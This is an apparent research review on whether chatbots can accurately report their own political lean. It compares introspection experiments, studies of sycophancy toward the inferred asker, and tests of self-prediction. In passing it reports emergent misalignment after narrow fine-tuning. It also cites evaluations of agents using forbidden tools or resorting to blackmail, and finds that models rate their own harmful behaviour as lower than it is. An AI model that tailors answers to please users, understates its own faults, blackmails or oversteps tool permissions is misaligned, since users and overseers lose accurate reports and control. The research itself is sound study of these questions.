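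Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to take risks or to avoid them, changing just one layer. The fine-tuning added almost the same direction to the activations whether the model was reading a training example or a description of the Battle of Trafalgar. In the version trained to avoid risk, the words most closely associated with this direction included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The researchers also trained a steering vector from scratch, without fine-tuning the model, and it made the model describe its attitude to risk at least as accurately as fine-tuning did. Their explanation is that the model already had a concept of risk, which many of its processes used. They think training pushed the model towards that concept, changing both its choices and its answers about itself.

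Bozoukov and colleagues found that a very small change was enough. They used an adapter, a set of extra weights that is trained while the model's original weights stay fixed. A layer normally turns an input x into Wx, and a rank-1 adapter changes this to Wx + α(Ax)B. Ax is a single number that depends on the input, B is a fixed list of numbers, and α sets the strength, so the adapter can only change the layer's output along one line, B, whatever the input. One such adapter on one layer matched much larger adapters on every layer for risk (100%) and insecure code (85%), and did somewhat worse in the word game (66% and 56%).

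The directions for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, even within the same model. Removing one from the other hardly affected the results, and a vector trained on risk produced fitting answers about insecure code only about 20% of the time. Models seem to have acquired a separate self-description with each trait. If they had a general ability to observe their own behaviour, one might expect the two directions to overlap.

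A single direction can represent "takes risks", but it can represent little about when, how much or with what exceptions. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Betley and colleagues had found that models could report having such a trigger. Gemma learned the behaviour almost perfectly, but did worse than the original model when asked about it. A political lean may have many such conditions, since it can vary with the subject and who is asking.

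### Whether the trait colours every answer

These findings suggest a less impressive explanation of the self-reports. If training pushes a model towards the concept of risk in everything it writes, the model will choose the riskier lottery and will also tend to say "risk" when asked to choose between the words "risk" and "safety". It might say the same about its user or about AI assistants in general, in which case its self-description would reflect a general tendency to say "risk" rather than knowledge of itself. Testing this requires asking the model the same question about other subjects.

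This objection applies especially to the models trained on wrong trivia answers. GPT-4.1 normally describes itself as helpful, so a model trained to answer incorrectly might say "unhelpful" out of habit alone when asked which it is. The full-size model gave itself its worst rating, 0.89, on this helpful-unhelpful scale.

The models trained on insecure code had no such habit, and they also rated themselves as more harmful. But they often replied with stray code, and in two of the four formats the researchers scored ambiguous replies as 0.5. This scoring would raise the average even for a model whose clear answers were all "harmless", so part of the 0.36 in the table may come from ambiguous replies.

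The results from Plunkett and colleagues are much harder to explain this way. A general tendency towards one concept can't produce 500 random weights, five for each of 100 characters, so GPT-4o must have used something more specific that it had learned about each character's choices.

A self-description influenced by a trait still depends on that trait, so the objection also weakens the self-knowledge account less than it first appears to. If pushing a model to the right on policy questions also made it call itself right-leaning, users could learn something about its lean from its self-assessment, even if the model had done nothing like introspection. To judge how much they could learn, they would need to know how the model describes other subjects.

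A more serious possibility is that training produces the behaviour and the self-description separately. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have taught their models to report the weights as a side effect, and Vaugrante and colleagues say much the same about their models' self-ratings. If so, behaviour and self-description could agree just after training and diverge later. The results from the smaller GPT-4.1 models are consistent with this, since the second round of training changed their self-ratings much more than their behaviour. A single steering vector changed both choices and descriptions, which is evidence against a complete separation, but the vector could still influence each through a separate route.

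### Noticing an inserted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a higher standard for introspection. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state through processes inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register that it is in the state before reporting it. A model that calls itself a transformer (the usual design for language models) because its developer trained it to say so meets the first condition but not the second. The same is true of a model that correctly calls itself left-leaning but would have said so whatever its politics.

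Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested Claude models by adding vectors that represent concepts to their activations. To find the vector for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations when a prompt asked about dust and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

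In a control test, the same vectors didn't make Claude more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply pushing it to agree. But Claude's ability to recognise the concept depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activations, Claude was more likely to say that it had meant the word, so its answer depended on its internal state. But it made up the reason it gave for using the word. The studies that Claude cited in the Opper poll could likewise have had nothing to do with how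 it reached its verdict.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether models in experiments like Lindsey's recognise that something has happened inside them. They suspect that the models only detect that something is odd. They couldn't test the versions of Claude that Lindsey used, so they repeated the test on open models. They also added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with statements such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama 3.1 70B reported these as injected thoughts too, although nobody had changed its activations. When it could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and no intervention, it did little better than chance. Gemma 3 27B couldn't tell the two kinds of manipulation apart either.

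Singh and colleagues also re-examined studies in which models learned to predict labels calculated from their own activations. A simple classifier given only a basic encoding of the input text did about as well as the models, so the text alone was enough to predict the labels. When the researchers removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

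Another of Lindsey's tests partly answers the first criticism. He inserted a concept into Claude's activations while it read an unrelated sentence. Claude could name the concept when asked what word it was thinking about, and could repeat the sentence exactly when asked to in a separate prompt, so it hadn't simply mistaken the concept for text in the prompt. This is still easier than telling a manipulated prompt from manipulated activations, and Lindsey suggests that an anomaly-detection mechanism may explain his main result.

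The criticism about surface cues doesn't apply well to the experiments with newly trained traits. Gemma received the same question about risk whether or not it had learned to take risks, so the wording can't explain why its answer changed. Singh and colleagues are also concerned that training models to report on themselves, as both Binder and colleagues and Plunkett and colleagues did, may create a new skill for that one task instead of bringing out a general ability.

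Singh and colleagues also argue that no behavioural test can establish introspection in a strong sense, in which one process monitors another. A model that labels a review as positive is using its internal states too, and nobody calls that introspection. This seems right, but the self-knowledge account doesn't require introspection in this strong sense, just as it doesn't require models to meet Zakharova's standard. Singh and colleagues accept that there is a weaker kind of self-knowledge, based on inference, but set it aside because it is comparatively easy to achieve.

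### From a new trait to a political lean

Surface cues become a problem again when the subject is politics. A model that has read about chatbots can give a plausible answer to "Are you left-leaning?" without any information about itself, whereas nobody could guess from the question alone that Macbeth wants low ceilings.

The traits in these experiments were also unusually easy to report. Risk-taking was the last thing the model had learned, every training example pointed the same way, and one word described it. A chatbot acquires its political lean throughout its training, and the lean covers thousands of topics on which the model may not be consistent.

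Whether a model can accurately report its political lean depends largely on how it stores that lean. Language models have a concept of left-wing politics. If training has pushed a model towards that concept in general, the mechanism that Wang and colleagues describe could lead it both to favour left-wing arguments and to call itself left-leaning. But the lean could consist of many separate habits, such as one for climate policy, one for abortion and one for taxes. This is a real possibility because the directions for risk and insecure code were unrelated. The model would then have to add up its habits to assess itself accurately, and none of these experiments showed a model doing that.

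Emergent misalignment is the closest parallel to a political lean. The GPT-4.1 models' training examples didn't directly teach them to insult people or give dangerous advice, but the models became harmful across many subjects, and their self-ratings reflected it. So a model can report a broad tendency that it wasn't directly trained to have. However, a single round of training on wrong trivia answers produced a large shift in measured harmfulness, from 0.07 to 0.71, whereas models' political lean is often described as slight. And *Strangers to Themselves* found that models' direct self-reports barely predicted their behavior for dispositions that nobody had deliberately installed.

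The experiments also removed the main competing explanation by design, because the model had no commentary to repeat. Even a weak influence from its own behaviour could therefore show up in its answers. When commentary already supplies the answer, the model's own tendencies could contribute a little or nothing, and the answer would be the same.

One could start by adapting the experiment by Betley and colleagues, fine-tuning a model to choose right-wing policies, without labelling them as right-wing, and asking about its political lean before and after. I would expect its self-assessment to move to the right if the change was large. But its first answer could still have either reflected its original, slighter lean or repeated commentary in its training data. Separating those two explanations requires changing the commentary as well.

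## The case that the answer is set by training and by who is asking

The trained-response account combines two possibilities with nearly opposite predictions. If post-training has fixed what a model says about its politics, the answer should stay much the same whoever asks, but if the model fits its answer to the person asking, the answer should vary.

### How training can install either answer

Developers can set a model's answer most directly through the example dialogues it imitates early in post-training. If some of these show a user asking "Are you politically biased?" and the assistant replying that it has no political views, the model learns to reply that way. It would learn to say "I may lean left, as many language models do" just as easily if the examples showed that reply instead. In both cases, the model learns the reply without any comparison to how it treats political subjects.

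Preference training changes how often a model gives replies that it already gives some of the time. Suppose a model sometimes claims to be neutral and sometimes mentions studies that found a political lean. Training makes the second reply more common if raters usually prefer it because it sounds more candid, and less common if they find the admission off-putting. Either could happen even if the developer never had a policy on the question. A model that was often rewarded in training for admitting it might be wrong about medicine or law may well admit to political bias too, even if no rater ever saw it do so.

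The same kind of training can teach a model to fit its answers to the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) cites Perez and colleagues, who found that models often agree with the answer a user prefers and that training on human feedback can make this worse.

Being trained to claim neutrality would explain the reasons most of the "centrist" models gave in the Opper poll. But a model could have given the same reasons just from having read its developer's public statements.

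### What developers' written rules ask for

OpenAI trains its models towards the Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants them to behave. It revised the document on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has GPT approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but GPT shouldn't infer that they want one just from what it thinks they would like to hear. When GPT draws on earlier conversations, it must also distinguish what users said from what it inferred about them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval".

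Higher-ranked defaults are harder to override. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the previous year's version, contextual cues or a user's history could override the weakest defaults, but only an explicit instruction could override stronger ones. Newsroom America lists objectivity among the stronger defaults that the new version keeps.

OpenAI doesn't want GPT to guess a user's politics and answer accordingly, but its rule on objectivity doesn't settle what GPT should say about its own politics. An objective reply to "Do you lean left?" might summarise the published tests, but a model trained to sound objective might simply call itself neutral. Under the Spec, GPT should also be honest about what it does and what it is uncertain about, which is a reason to admit a lean. A section OpenAI added in August 2026, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", might be another reason, if a political lean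 counts as a limit. But OpenAI treats expressing personal opinions as a form of political bias, and it uses its bias test to find behaviour to correct. Training a model not to say "I support higher taxes" could easily discourage it from saying "I lean left" as well.

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude, which Mowshowitz describes as emphasising character and virtue, whereas OpenAI sets rules of action. Endorsing left-wing policies would go against Claude's training in political neutrality, but it is less clear that reporting a slight lean found by tests of similar models would. If post-training did produce Claude's "left-leaning" answer in the Opper poll, training in candour is a more likely cause than training in neutrality.

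Written rules are an imperfect guide to how models behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Claude's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

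### The same questions from a different asker

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much a model's political answers depend on who is asking. In April 2026 they gave six models the 62 statements of the Political Compass test, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, changing only how the asker introduced himself. They collected 30,990 responses in all.

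Every model leaned left on all three sets of questions when given no introduction. Average scores on the Political Compass ranged from −1.23 to −0.42, where −2 is furthest left and +2 furthest right. On the Pew quiz, which runs from −1 to +1, they ranged from −0.70 to −0.18. A tendency to agree with statements can't explain the Political Compass scores, because the test has 36 right-wing statements and only 20 left-wing ones, so a model that agreed with everything would score slightly to the right.

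For the survey questions, the researchers compared each model's answer with those of real Democrats and Republicans. They measured how many steps along the answer scale people's answers would have to move, on average, to match the model's. By this measure, the models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of all the questions and on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan ones.

The researchers then introduced the asker with the words "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat" in place of "conservative Republican". In a separate test on the 30 most partisan questions, they had each model name the answer the asker wanted to hear before giving its own.

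| Asker | Model's answer closer to Democrats (range across models, 500 questions) | Model says asker wants the Democratic answer (average, 30 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

For the conservative asker, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. Five of them also moved right of centre on the Political Compass. GPT-4o moved from −1.12 to −0.50, which is still left of centre.

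Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models moved 8.0 times as far right for the conservative as they moved left for the progressive. The exact ratio means little because the average leftward shift was only 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, and when the researchers averaged four runs, the models got no closer to Democrats at all. The percentages in the table show a smaller asymmetry, with shifts of 10 to 17 points to the left and 28 to 62 points to the right. The models also had little room to move left. They started at 70–77%, so they could gain at most 30 points, and they gained roughly half of what was available. Much of the asymmetry may therefore come from where the models started, which is also how Törnberg and Schimmel interpret it.

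### Who the model thinks is asking

"As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is ambiguous. A model might take it as information about the user or as a request to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel think the models were mainly accommodating the user, partly because those that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). In their view, the models more committed to the left would have moved less if they were merely following an instruction. But the same pattern would appear if every model had played a conservative, because they would all have ended up in about the same place and those that started further left would have moved further to get there. Six models are also very few for a correlation.

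Their tests with think tanks are more convincing because the introductions did not invite the model to play a part. They introduced some questions as coming from "a researcher at the Heritage Foundation", which is conservative, or at the progressive Center for American Progress. The answers shifted in the same pattern, but by less. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found that answers followed the user's politics when they gave models a short biography of the user and left the survey question unchanged. Among models with enough usable answers, a liberal biography moved every model in the liberal direction, and a conservative one moved every model in the conservative direction. The user's stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education.

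Törnberg and Schimmel go further and suggest that much of the ordinary left lean may also be accommodation. When they asked models to describe the likely asker of a question with no introduction, 94% of 353 descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as evidence. The models also named the Democratic answer as the one this asker wanted 75% of the time. On this view, models give left-leaning answers to political tests because they infer that the asker is an academic who wants those answers.

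Their other results give this suggestion little support. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed the default asker at 3.9, almost exactly in the middle. When the asker became a retiree, a civics student or "an ordinary American", the average answer hardly changed, always shifting less than a tenth as far as it did for the conservative Republican. GPT-5 moved more, about a fifth as far for the ordinary American as for the conservative. If the models leaned left mainly to please an academic, a retiree should have received noticeably different answers.

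The 75% figure could also have a simpler explanation. Each model guessed which answer the asker wanted and gave its own in the same reply, so it may have assumed that the asker wanted the answer it considered correct. Törnberg and Schimmel treat these guesses as evidence of how models read a prompt, not of the process that produces the models' answers, and they don't claim that the lean would disappear under a truly neutral prompt. Their study shows clearly that a stated political identity can change a model's answers, but only weakly suggests that an imagined researcher causes the usual lean.

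### Admitting a lean because the asker expects it

The models in these experiments answered questions about policy, not about their own politics. If the result also applies to questions about their own politics, a model might admit to leaning left because it thinks the questioner is a researcher who expects that admission. The Opper poll had fixed options and no system prompt, much like the tests in which models had guessed that a researcher was asking. But five of the six models in the poll chose "centrist", so the format alone can't explain Claude's answer. Claude would also have had to guess differently about what the researcher expected, or be more willing than the other models to give the expected answer.

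The wording of a question can also reveal what the asker expects. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed models. Building an assumption into the question moved answers by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for changing the terms, though the questions in the assumption test also differed in other ways. "Why do you lean left?" also contains an assumption, so a model's agreement may only reflect the way the question was asked.

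This explanation overlaps with the commentary account. A model can predict that a researcher expects a left lean only if it has learned what researchers usually find, probably from published tests. Public commentary would then be the source of the answer, and the model's prediction about who is asking would determine whether it gave that answer. Under either explanation, removing the published tests from the training data could stop the model from describing itself as left-leaning, so that experiment alone wouldn't show which is right.

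Varying who asks would better separate these explanations. A conservative who asks whether a chatbot is biased probably suspects a left-wing bias. If the model gives people the answer they expect, it should report a left lean more readily to a conservative than to a progressive, even as its policy answers move to the right. If its self-assessment instead reflects its behavior in that conversation, it should describe itself as further right to the conservative than to the progressive. A model that only repeats published findings would give both people the same answer.

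This test couldn't distinguish repetition from a fixed reply learned in post-training, because that reply would also stay the same. It would help to compare the model's answers before and after post-training, using a prompt that casts it as an assistant both times. If the model's answers already included an admission of political lean beforehand, post-training didn't introduce that admission, though it may have changed how often it appears.

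Researchers could also vary the asker's expectation and the evidence separately. Half the prompts would say that the asker expects the model to be neutral, and half that the asker expects it to lean left. In each half, some prompts would summarise a study that found a lean and others a study that found none. If the answers matched the asker's expectation regardless of the study, that would suggest that the model fits its answers to the asker. If they followed the study instead, that would suggest that it draws on commentary. A strong effect of expectation would show only that models can fit their self-assessments to the asker, not that they do so in ordinary use. To test that, researchers would also need to use prompts that don't state an expectation and ask the model, in a separate conversation, to infer what the asker wants.

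## Does the answer describe this model or AI assistants in general?

Comparing a model's self-assessment with its measured lean can't show where the self-assessment came from. A left-leaning model would be right to answer "left" whether it repeated public commentary or drew on its own tendencies.

### Why a correct answer settles little

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means that the observation favors neither.

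Suppose a model with self-knowledge usually describes its political lean correctly, while a model that repeats commentary answers "left" 80% of the time, whatever its own lean. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Model and answer | Probability on the self-knowledge account | Probability on the commentary account | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning model answers "left" | 80% | 80% | 1 |
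| Left-leaning model answers "balanced" | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Balanced model answers "left" | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |
| Balanced model answers "balanced" | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |

Someone who starts with even odds between the two accounts learns nothing from the left-leaning model's answers, however many they collect, because each one multiplies the odds by 1. If the balanced model answers "left", the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of the commentary account, a probability of about 89%. If it answers "balanced", the odds become 4.5 to 1 in favour of the self-knowledge account, or about 82%.

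Different numbers would lead to much the same conclusion. Even if self-knowledge made a left-leaning model answer "left" 95% of the time, the ratio for that answer would rise only to about 1.2. To get a ratio far from 1, researchers need a model whose politics commentators have described wrongly.

Training can teach a model to call itself neutral, so a balanced model is not ideal for testing whether a model's answer describes itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, called itself centrist and gave both sides in nearly all its answers in the Washington Post's test. This is evidence that Gemini doesn't simply repeat findings that AI models lean left, but neutrality training explains its answer as well as self-knowledge does. A right-leaning model would be a better test, because it would answer "right" if it drew on self-knowledge, "left" if it repeated commentary about AI models, and "neutral"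 if it followed neutrality training. Published tests have found few right-leaning models.

Researchers can get around this shortage by asking about individual issues. A model that leans left overall may be balanced on gun control, for example, or further left than other models on taxes. If it relied on commentary about chatbots in general, it would describe itself wrongly on those issues.

### People and their observers

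Psychologists faced a similar problem with people's explanations of their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, as they would for a stranger. In one study, passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned the pair's position, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it.

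Nisbett and Bellows tested whether people have any special insight into their own judgements by comparing their explanations with the guesses of outsiders. They had women read a candidate's application for a job at a crisis centre, and varied five details, such as whether the candidate was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the candidate in four ways and then reported how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who hadn't read the application guessed how such details would influence their own judgements. The researchers calculated each detail's true effect by comparing the ratings of readers who had and hadn't seen it.

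| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had influenced their ratings of the candidate's intelligence, but the observers knew it just as well (0.98), because it is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has just a general description of the situation.

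Each of these correlations covers only five details. The researchers also averaged the reports, so if one reader knew that spilled coffee bothered her unusually, her report would have barely changed the result. A later reanalysis of the same study concluded that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article's legacy mixed because it was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but no research programme was continuing its work.

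The standard doesn't depend on those results, and it is easier to apply to chatbots than to people. Researchers can put one model in the same situation hundreds of times, so they can measure its behavior without averaging over a group. They can also use the model as its own observer by asking it the same question about AI assistants in general.

### Asking about "you" and about AI in general

Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar did this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine evaluations, sets of test situations in which researchers can count how often a model does something. Five measured how often the model answered factual questions correctly, abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, chose a wrong answer that earned more points, discriminated between demographic groups, and lied under pressure. Two tested whether an AI agent would use forbidden tools or resort to acts such as blackmail.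 The last two measured how often the model, working as an airline's customer-service agent, broke the airline's rules and how often it passed the customer to a human. None of the nine measures political lean.

The twelve models came from six companies. Three of them (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) counted twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the one about abandoning correct answers, for example, the conditions are academic subjects, and a model might give in more often on law than on chemistry. The researchers measured how often each model gave in on each subject, had the model predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

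The key comparison was a generic-subject control, which used the same question but made it about "capable AI agents in general". If a model knows something about itself in particular, its answers should predict its own behaviour better when the question is about itself than when it is about AI agents in general.

| What the researchers used to predict a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
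| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its answer about AI in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing its own results in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Another model's answer about it, after seeing those results | +0.28 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
| Its answer about AI in general, after seeing the exact test items | +0.28 |
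| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact test items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

A typical political self-assessment is most like the first row, because the user asks a general question and the model sees no examples of its own behaviour. In that row, the models' answers had almost no relation to what they did. Seeing the exact test items made the models' answers about themselves more accurate, but no more accurate than their answers about AI in general (+0.24 versus +0.28). That difference is too small to show that the general question was better. A large advantage for the question about "you" is unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval for that advantage ran from −0.10 to +0.03.

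Other models' answers about themselves did even better. This may be partly because averaging several models' answers removes some of their random errors. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each model was reporting something only it could know.

A model might also answer the question about AI in general by considering what it would do itself. Its answers about itself and about AI in general would then be equally accurate, although both depended on its own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar tested for this by comparing each model's answers with every model's behaviour. If the answers depended on a model's own tendencies, they should have matched that model's behaviour best. The correlation was +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and only slightly lower, at +0.25, with other models' behaviour.

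The result also held when the wording changed. Even the questions about AI in general described the situation as happening to "you", so the researchers rewrote the descriptions without that word and tested the six smaller models again. With the exact items, the correlation was +0.37 for the model itself and +0.38 for AI in general. The researchers also gave these six models each model's name, including their own, and had them predict that model's accuracy on factual questions they weren't shown. The models did about as well for their own names (+0.16) as for the others (+0.15), and all five of the other models predicted Llama 3.3's accuracy better than it did.

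The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', although the confidence interval (−0.12 to +0.17) allows for a modest improvement. The researchers also trained Llama 3.3 to predict features of its next reply, as Binder and colleagues had done with earlier models. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour only rose from +0.18 to +0.19. Predicting a single reply seems to be a different ability from knowing one's own general tendencies, such as a political lean.

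### How much there was to know

If all models behave alike, a perfectly self-aware model can't do better than one that describes AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's behaviour was its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between one model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models. The noise ceiling, c, is the highest correlation any predictor could reach, given random measurement error. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for. So, leaving out measurement error, (r_pool / c)² is roughly the share of the variation in the model's rates that it has in common with the other models, and the rest is specific to it.

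With an illustrative ceiling of 0.9, if r_pool is 0.81, the ratio of r_pool to the ceiling is 0.9, its square is 0.81, and the model-specific share is 0.19. If r_pool is 0.45, the ratio is 0.5, its square is 0.25, and the share is 0.75. In the second case, a model's self-description could contain far more information specific to that model.

The actual estimates ranged from about 0.04 for factual questions to about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. The factual questions are therefore a weak test of self-knowledge, since models find the same subjects hard. The airline evaluations should be a better test, and there the questions about "you" predicted the results better than those about AI in general: +0.11 against −0.09 for breaking the rules, and +0.22 against +0.02 for passing customers to a human. Self-knowledge would produce this pattern, but other models' answers about themselves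 predicted the results about as well (+0.24 and +0.21). Each of these correlations also covers only seven conditions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The evaluation on demographic discrimination is the closest of the nine to political bias. It asks for yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs, parole and similar matters. The researchers compared how often a model decided in favour of a 40-year-old white man with how often it favoured people of other ages, sexes and races, and asked the model to predict those gaps. The model-specific share was about 0.76, so there was much a model could know about itself in particular. When the model saw only a description of the evaluation, the correlation between predicted and actual gaps was −0.11 for questions about itself and +0.15 for questions about AI in general. When it saw the exact items, the correlation was +0.26 for both.

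The discrimination evaluation also produced some of the study's best evidence for self-knowledge. After the researchers removed the part of each model's behaviour that other models' behaviour could predict, the answers models gave about themselves when shown the exact items still correlated with the remainder at +0.15. The correlation across all nine evaluations was +0.12. However, a model could achieve this without knowing anything about itself, by reading the items carefully and noticing something that the other models' average had missed. Answers based only on a description added nothing reliable (+0.04).

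These correlations show whether a model knows where it behaves worse or better, such as in which subjects it gives in to users, but not whether it knows that it gives in unusually often overall. The overall rate is closer to what a user is asking about with "Do you lean left?" In the same study, when models overestimated or underestimated their own rates, other models' self-reports were off by nearly the same amount. On the forbidden tools, for instance, both were too low by 32 percentage points. So the models seem to have shared an overall estimate too, at least for these behaviours.

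### A flattering difference

Asking about "you" did shift the answers in a consistently flattering direction. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models gave rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI in general when given only a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact items. For correct answers to factual questions, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves slightly higher rates. The shift disappeared for demographic discrimination, where the measured gap could go in either direction and neither was clearly more flattering.

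One reason may be that models treat "Would you do this?" as a question about the rule they have learned to follow, and answer "I would not," but treat the question about AI in general as a request to estimate how often something happens. When the six smaller models answered from a description, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly 0, compared with 49% of their answers to the same question about AI in general.

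If models treat political bias as a fault, the same shift would lead them to describe themselves as more balanced than other chatbots. Grok's answer in the Opper poll fits this pattern, since it contrasted Grok with GPT and Claude. A model could give the same answer without any information about how it differs from its rivals, so the answer does not show that Grok has such information. Claude's answer applied the general finding to Claude itself, which is harder to explain as self-flattery, unless training had made admitting bias look better than denying it.

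The results might also not fully carry over to politics, because the press has written a great deal about whether chatbots lean left but hardly anything about which academic subjects make them abandon a correct answer. A model therefore has more to repeat when the question is political. That should make its answers about AI in general more accurate, and any contribution from self-knowledge harder to detect.

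### Comparing a model with its near twin

If GPT-4o predicts its own behaviour better than Llama can, the reason may simply be that Llama is too different from it, and a close relative of GPT-4o might do equally well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity between models in a study of 21 models with downloadable weights. Some were almost identical, differing only in the random numbers from which their training started.

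The researchers used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured a model's preference directly from its probabilities, as log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence), and also asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model has access to its own preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

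The models judged grammar well when asked, but their answers correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, never above 0.25. A model's answers predicted a very similar model's probabilities about as well as its own. A second experiment, in which models chose the likelier next word, gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words that had no right answer. Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might do better. In a political version of this test, researchers should compare Claude with the model most like it as well as with GPT.

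*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) applied the same standard to temperature, the randomness setting in the experiment that Zakharova discusses. Under their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation.

In one experiment, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (monsters from a video game) and then judged whether their sampling temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when it asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either.

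A model could make the same mistake about politics. If a user asks for an essay in favour of higher taxes and then asks whether the model leans left, the model may treat the essay as evidence of its own lean, even though the user chose the side.

### Looking where models disagree

Agreement between models can also hide real self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's success on a question is easier to predict from its own activations than from those of another model reading the same question. They trained simple classifiers on each set of activations to make the prediction.

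On the full sets of questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so signs that one model would succeed were usually signs that the other would too. The researchers then tested the classifiers only on questions that just one of the models had answered correctly. On these, the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but still none for maths.

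This is evidence of privileged information inside the models, but not of privileged self-reports, because Ashuach and colleagues never asked the models to predict their own success. A model's activations could contain information about its political lean that doesn't affect its answers. The study also shows why a political test should concentrate on issues where models differ from one another. If nearly all chatbots favour the left on climate policy, a model's description of its own lean on that issue can't show whether it has any information about itself in particular.

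### A political version of the test

Researchers could combine these methods to test political self-assessments in five steps:

1. Measure how often the model's answers favour the left on each of several dozen issues, using tasks such as essays and policy questions. Do the same for other models, including a close relative.
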